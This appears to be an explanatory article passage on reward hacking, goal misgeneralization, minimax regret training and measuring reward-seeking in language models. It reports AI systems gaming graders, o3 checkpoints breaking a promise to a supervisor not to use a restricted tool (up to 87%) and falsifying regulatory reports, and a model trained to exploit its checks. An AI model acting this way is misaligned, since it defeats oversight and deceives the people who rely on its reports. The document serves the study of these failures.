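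Early stopping cannot fix the reward. In the cleaning example, stopping at the best point gives a true reward of 1.33, although 2 is possible. Early stopping also doesn't help if training on the proxy lowers the true reward from the start, or if the model learns the loophole before it learns anything useful.

### The limits of a true measure

A held-out measure detects only the faults it covers. Mahmoud and colleagues also scored their medical models on HealthBench, an independent set of medical conversations. With the weak grader, this score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score improved until the end of training, so a designer relying on it would have had no reason to stop early.

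The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. HealthBench's own rubrics have a similar imbalance, which may be why the fault did not show in the score. At least one held-out measure should therefore assess the whole result differently from the reward.

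The designer also has to keep the measure out of training. If it is added to the reward, the model will learn to satisfy it too, and the measure will no longer provide independent evidence.

Sometimes a true measure takes too many resources to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs fewer. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, let it write answers, and calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores. However, the researchers ran each setting only once, and the signal can't detect faults in the rubric itself.

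Pan and colleagues tested three detectors on five tasks, trying to identify bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where chance is 50%. A policy that acts differently from the trusted one may be worse or better at the task, and the size of the difference doesn't show which.

### Penalising departures from the starting policy

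Under the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, with weight β, the optimal policy changes the ratio between two answers only if their proxy rewards differ. An honest answer and a hack that both earn full reward therefore keep their starting ratio. Suppose these answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 1% of the starting model's answers are hacks. The optimal policies are then:

| Honest answers at the start | β | Hacks | Honest answers | Wrong answers |
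|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 5% | 95% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3% | 0.3% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.4% |

On problems the model can often solve, a moderate penalty lets it improve greatly while hacks stay fairly rare. On very hard problems, a strong penalty prevents almost all learning, and a weaker one lets hacks dominate. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that models turn to the loophole when honest reward is scarce. However, the table describes the optimum, and training may change the ratio before it reaches that point because policy gradients tend to make common behaviour more common.

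The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) therefore concludes that the penalty keeps hacking rare only if the starting model seldom hacks and the allowed distance is small. In practice, the penalty's weight, β, is often tiny. Wu and Tang used 0.001, as did Deng, Huang and colleagues, and it was the default in the SimHack runs. At that weight, the penalty for moving from 1% hacks to 100% is about 0.001 × ln 100, or 0.005. The reward for passing the check in Wu and Tang's task was 3, so the penalty could not have prevented the hacking.

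*Correlated Proxies* proves that a penalty for deviating from the base policy can prevent reward hacking when the proxy and true rewards correlate under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that this requires a base policy that already performs well. If the base policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the new policy poor, and a weak one allows hacking again. The designer can choose the penalty strength β the same way as the training length, by trying several values and comparing the results on the true measure. If every value either prevents learning or allows hacking, the designer can still repair the reward or improve the base policy.

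## Testing which goal the policy has learned

Even if the reward is correct, a policy can earn nearly all of it in training while pursuing a different goal from the one the designer intended. To detect this, the designer has to test the policy in episodes where the two goals require different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

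The two goals had earned the same reward in every training episode, so longer training could not have helped. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent the policy from learning the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the original study tested no share between zero and 2%. They asked what happens when episodes that reward the two goals differently are rare.

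### Why a high score cannot rule out the wrong goal

Suppose 1% of training episodes separate the goals and an agent can earn at most 1 in any episode. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly earns 1 in the other 99% of episodes. Even if it earns nothing in the separating episodes, it averages 0.99, so it loses at most 1% of the achievable return. Training that stops at any policy within 2% of the optimum may therefore stop at this one. The loss may be even smaller, because an agent running to the right will sometimes bump into the coin on the way.

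The calculation assumes that every episode offers the same maximum return. If the separating episodes offered ten times as much as the others, a policy that failed all of them would lose about 9% of the achievable return. A designer who can recognise these episodes can therefore increase the return lost to this mistake by including more of them or raising their reward.

Testing on the usual mix of episodes is also an inefficient way to detect a wrong goal. Suppose 1% of episodes are separating ones. A policy with the right goal succeeds in 95% of all episodes, and one with the wrong goal succeeds in none of the separating episodes and 95% of the others. Their overall success rates are then 95% and 94.05%, and each policy would need about 4,600 test episodes for this difference to reach two standard errors. In 20 separating episodes, the first policy would succeed about 19 times and the second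 never.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and call a level separating if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal loses more than C of the true return in that level. In all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true one. Let α be the share of separating levels in training, β their share in later use, and ε how far from the optimum training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the training optimum pursues the wrong goal in later use and loses more than βC of the true return. For example, with α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 90% and C = 0.8, that policy loses more than 0.72.

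The theorem shows that training could return such a policy, but not how likely that is. Which goal an agent learns depends on what the network picks up most easily. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how agents generalise. Simplicity also matters, since the agents Elliott and colleagues trained headed for the corner before they learned to head for the cheese.

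### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, so a rare failure costs little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the largest expected regret in any level instead:

minimise over policies [maximum over levels of regret(policy, level)]

This objective is called minimax expected regret. One can picture a second program, the adversary, that always picks the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the policy ignores the coin, the adversary picks levels where the coin is away from the end, and the loss rises from 1% to nearly 100%.

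Their second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε of the true return under any later mix of the same levels. When the policy can observe the whole level, a single policy could act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mix of them. When the policy observes only part of the level, the bound also has to include the regret that no single policy could avoid.

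An adversary that looked for the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, could choose useless levels. If walls completely surround the cheese in a maze, every policy earns zero there, so the level has the lowest possible return but zero regret, and a policy can learn nothing from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the levels with the lowest return can lead to the wrong goal when some levels offer little reward to any policy.

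### The mouse and the cheese

One study trained agents with PPO in three kinds of maze on a 15-by-15 grid. In the first, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, so it might learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, so the mouse might learn to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The levels used to tell the two goals apart have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time there collecting more keys than it can use.

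The researchers varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained with none and with nothing else. They then tested each agent on 256 separating levels. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the fixed mix. Two other methods approximated the adversary:

- PLR keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret. It alternates between sampling new levels for the store and training on the levels already there.
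- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels, so it can produce many variants of a useful one.

Both methods need an estimate of regret. The researchers' practical estimate was the highest return the agent had earned in a level minus its recent average return there. For comparison, they also computed the best possible return exactly with a graph algorithm, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

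In the corner and key mazes, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the intended goal from the wrong one. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. Training for substantially longer helped slightly in the dish maze, which is consistent with the fact that a policy closer to the optimum can lose less reward by pursuing the wrong goal.

In the corner maze, all versions of PLR and ACCEL taught the intended goal when the share of separating levels was 1%, and some did so at lower shares. Their adversaries picked separating levels far more often than chance, so a policy that pursued the wrong goal lost more reward in training. ACCEL with exact regret taught the intended goal in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

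The researchers also mapped what each mouse had learned by fixing the walls and the mouse's starting square, moving the cheese to each of 122 positions and recording the return. Mice trained with a higher share of separating levels or a better method reached the cheese in a larger part of the maze. Such a map is easy to make in any task where the designer can move the target, and it shows partial learning that a single average would hide.

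### Where minimax training failed

Every version except ACCEL with exact regret taught the wrong goal when separating levels made up too small a share of the original mix. An adversary can keep only levels it encounters, so when the mix contained no separating levels, PLR had none to select. The edits in the main ACCEL experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the policy from learning the wrong goal even with no separating levels in the original mix.

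Errors in the regret estimate can also lead the adversary to choose the wrong levels. In the key maze, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Suppose each chest is worth 1 and the highest possible return in a separating level is 3, but the mouse has never earned more than 1 there and averages 1. The estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is 2. An ordinary level where the mouse has once earned 3 and averages 2.5 has an estimated regret of 0.5, so the adversary chooses that level instead. The separating levels contained few chests, so high returns there were rare, and ACCEL's greater freedom to edit levels apparently made the error worse.

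The method's main advantage is that the designer does not need to know the wrong goal in advance. But it assumes that the reward remains correct in the rare levels the adversary finds, which are often the situations the designer thought about least. If the reward is wrong in those levels, the adversary will concentrate training on them.

### When the wrong goal is the grader's approval

A language model trained by reinforcement learning may learn a goal that a test like moving the coin cannot distinguish from the intended one. During training, a grader, which is a program or another model, scores each answer. The model may learn to do what the user or developer wants, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second tendency reward-seeking.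 It defines this as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeking model behaves well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

Minimax training does not protect against reward-seeking. A model that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward in every episode, so its regret, measured by the grader's score, is always zero. If the designer penalises a bad behaviour, the model may learn only that the grader now penalises it. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that widening the range of training tasks will not be enough to remove reward-seeking.

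The written reasoning of some models shows this tendency. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, and stray text next to the request described a grader that rewards even numbers. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model answered 4. But a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and written reasoning often does not determine the final action. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

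### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and measured how its behaviour changed:

1. They chose a harmless choice of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression, called a list comprehension, or with an explicit loop.
2. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, papers and training manuals. In one set, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
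3. They trained one copy of the model on each set, using about 20 million tokens per copy. The documents describe what the grader and users prefer but not how AI models respond, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions.

The grader gap is the percentage of the first copy's programs that use comprehensions minus the percentage of the second's. If these are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap.

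The documents need to describe the preferences of a second party, here the users. In early experiments they described only one party's preferences, and the models often inferred that others shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law requires comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must approve of the law, and used comprehensions. With only one preference in the documents, such a model looks the same as one whose goal is to follow the law itself.

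The researchers could instead have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model might have disbelieved the statement or recognised that it was being tested. In some transcripts, models sided with the users because they suspected that the test would reward doing so.

To compare tasks, the study converts each rate p to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], because rates close to 0% or 100% have little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 40% to 90% is an increase of 2.6, and a rise from 90% to 99% is an increase of 2.4.

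To test the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main experiments used several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. Training had evidently made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to stated preferences in general.

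The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In their test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but it cannot complete the task without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
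|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the earlier checkpoint and large for the later one.

The later checkpoint already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Documents saying that the grader rewards completion left this rate almost unchanged, while documents saying that it rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%. The checkpoint may already have expected a reward for completing tasks, but the experiment does not establish this. For the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made all the copies more honest,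 whichever preference the documents attributed to the grader.

Ordinary honesty tests can also mislead. A developer who saw only the copy of the later checkpoint with the 9% result might consider it fairly trustworthy, although the same checkpoint broke most of its promises when it had learned that the grader rewards something else.

Training in reward hacking also changed the method's results. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit its checks. This version's mean gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change for a second model, Kimi K2.5. This matches Redwood's judgement that Kimi had learned to hack less thoroughly.

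### How far the result reaches

The researchers tested intermediate checkpoints from the o3 run, which included no safety training. The rates therefore do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, and the experiment does not show whether safety training would have reduced the gap or only taught the model to expect a different grader.

All the checkpoints come from a single run, so the upward trend might partly reflect something particular to that run. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues matched the fictional documents for the two sides in length, tone and variety, but they cannot rule out some other difference that favoured the grader. In some environments the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them, so a small gap there could mean that the belief was not active.

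*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect reported for o3. This was a project for a training course on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning with checked answers doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

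### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In the mazes, more varied levels helped the agent learn the intended goal. But the o3 experiments suggest that variety in training may also favour strategies that work in many environments, including guessing what the grader will reward.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of this process, divides a model's answers into those that reason about the reward (reward-seeking) and those that rely on a skill suited to the task (a local skill). Reward-seeking becomes more common when it gets more reward than the local skill. The more often the model uses either approach, the faster that approach improves. In a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate because it gets more reward from the start or because it improves faster.

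With several environments, practice in one also helps in the others. Suppose that practice elsewhere counts for a fraction c of practice in the same environment. If a fixed training budget of 1 is split equally among N environments, the effective practice in each is

[1 + c(N − 1)] / N

Let c be 0.2 for reward-seeking, because working out what a grader wants is similar everywhere, and 0.02 for local skills. These values are invented:

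| Environments | Reward-seeking | Local skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 7.0 |

Dividing the training budget among more environments reduces effective practice of both strategies, but it affects the local skill much more. A strategy that was too rare or too weak to dominate when training used one environment may therefore dominate when it uses a hundred.

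The essay trains the model until it stops changing, instead of fixing the budget, and reaches a similar conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win out over local skills, and the relationship is close to a straight line on log-log axes. The result requires reward-seeking to earn more than local skills on average and to transfer at least as well.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and the researchers want these measurements to provide a common basis for testing them.

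The toy model does not show that task variety must produce reward-seeking. Working out what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it may transfer just as well. In that case, variety favours both strategies over local tricks, but neither over the other. If the grader is accurate, both earn the same reward, and the one that was more common at the start has the advantage. If the grader makes mistakes that the model can predict, reward-seeking earns more. The quality of the grader may therefore matter more as the range of tasks grows.

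The toy model also makes the strong assumptions that every answer is either reward-seeking or not, and that improving a local skill does not improve reward-seeking answers. In practice, a policy that can identify what a grader rewards still needs the skill to produce it. A reader of the essay objected that the toy model does not account for the difficulty of learning a skill. If reward-seeking depends on the local skill anyway, improving that skill alone may be more efficient.

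### Choosing the kind of variety

Moving the coin and adding unrelated games both make training more varied, but only moving the coin makes running to the right lose reward. Adding games may even reduce how often the agent practices telling the intended goal from a proxy in each game. If 1% of 100,000 training episodes separate the two goals, an agent trained on a single game sees 1,000 such episodes. If the same budget is split evenly across 100 games, each game has only 10, and what the agent learns in one game may not transfer to the next.

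The designer can therefore start by listing the simplest goals that would earn nearly full reward, such as reaching a fixed place or a nearby object, or completing an intermediate step like collecting keys. For each goal, the designer can build levels where pursuing it fails, then use some for training and keep others for testing. The maze results suggest that these levels should make up about 10% of ordinary training, or less if a reliable estimate of regret is available. The right share depends on the task, so the designer should use the test levels to check whether the chosen share was high enough.

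For a language model, the designer also needs to measure the grader gap at several checkpoints. The designer could train the same starting model once on 10 kinds of task and once on 100, using the same compute each time, then compare the two runs on separating episodes and on the grader gap. If the more varied run does better on separating episodes but has a larger grader gap, the added variety has corrected mistakes about the task while making the model more dependent on its prediction of what the grader will reward. Improving the grader would then be a better next step than adding more tasks.
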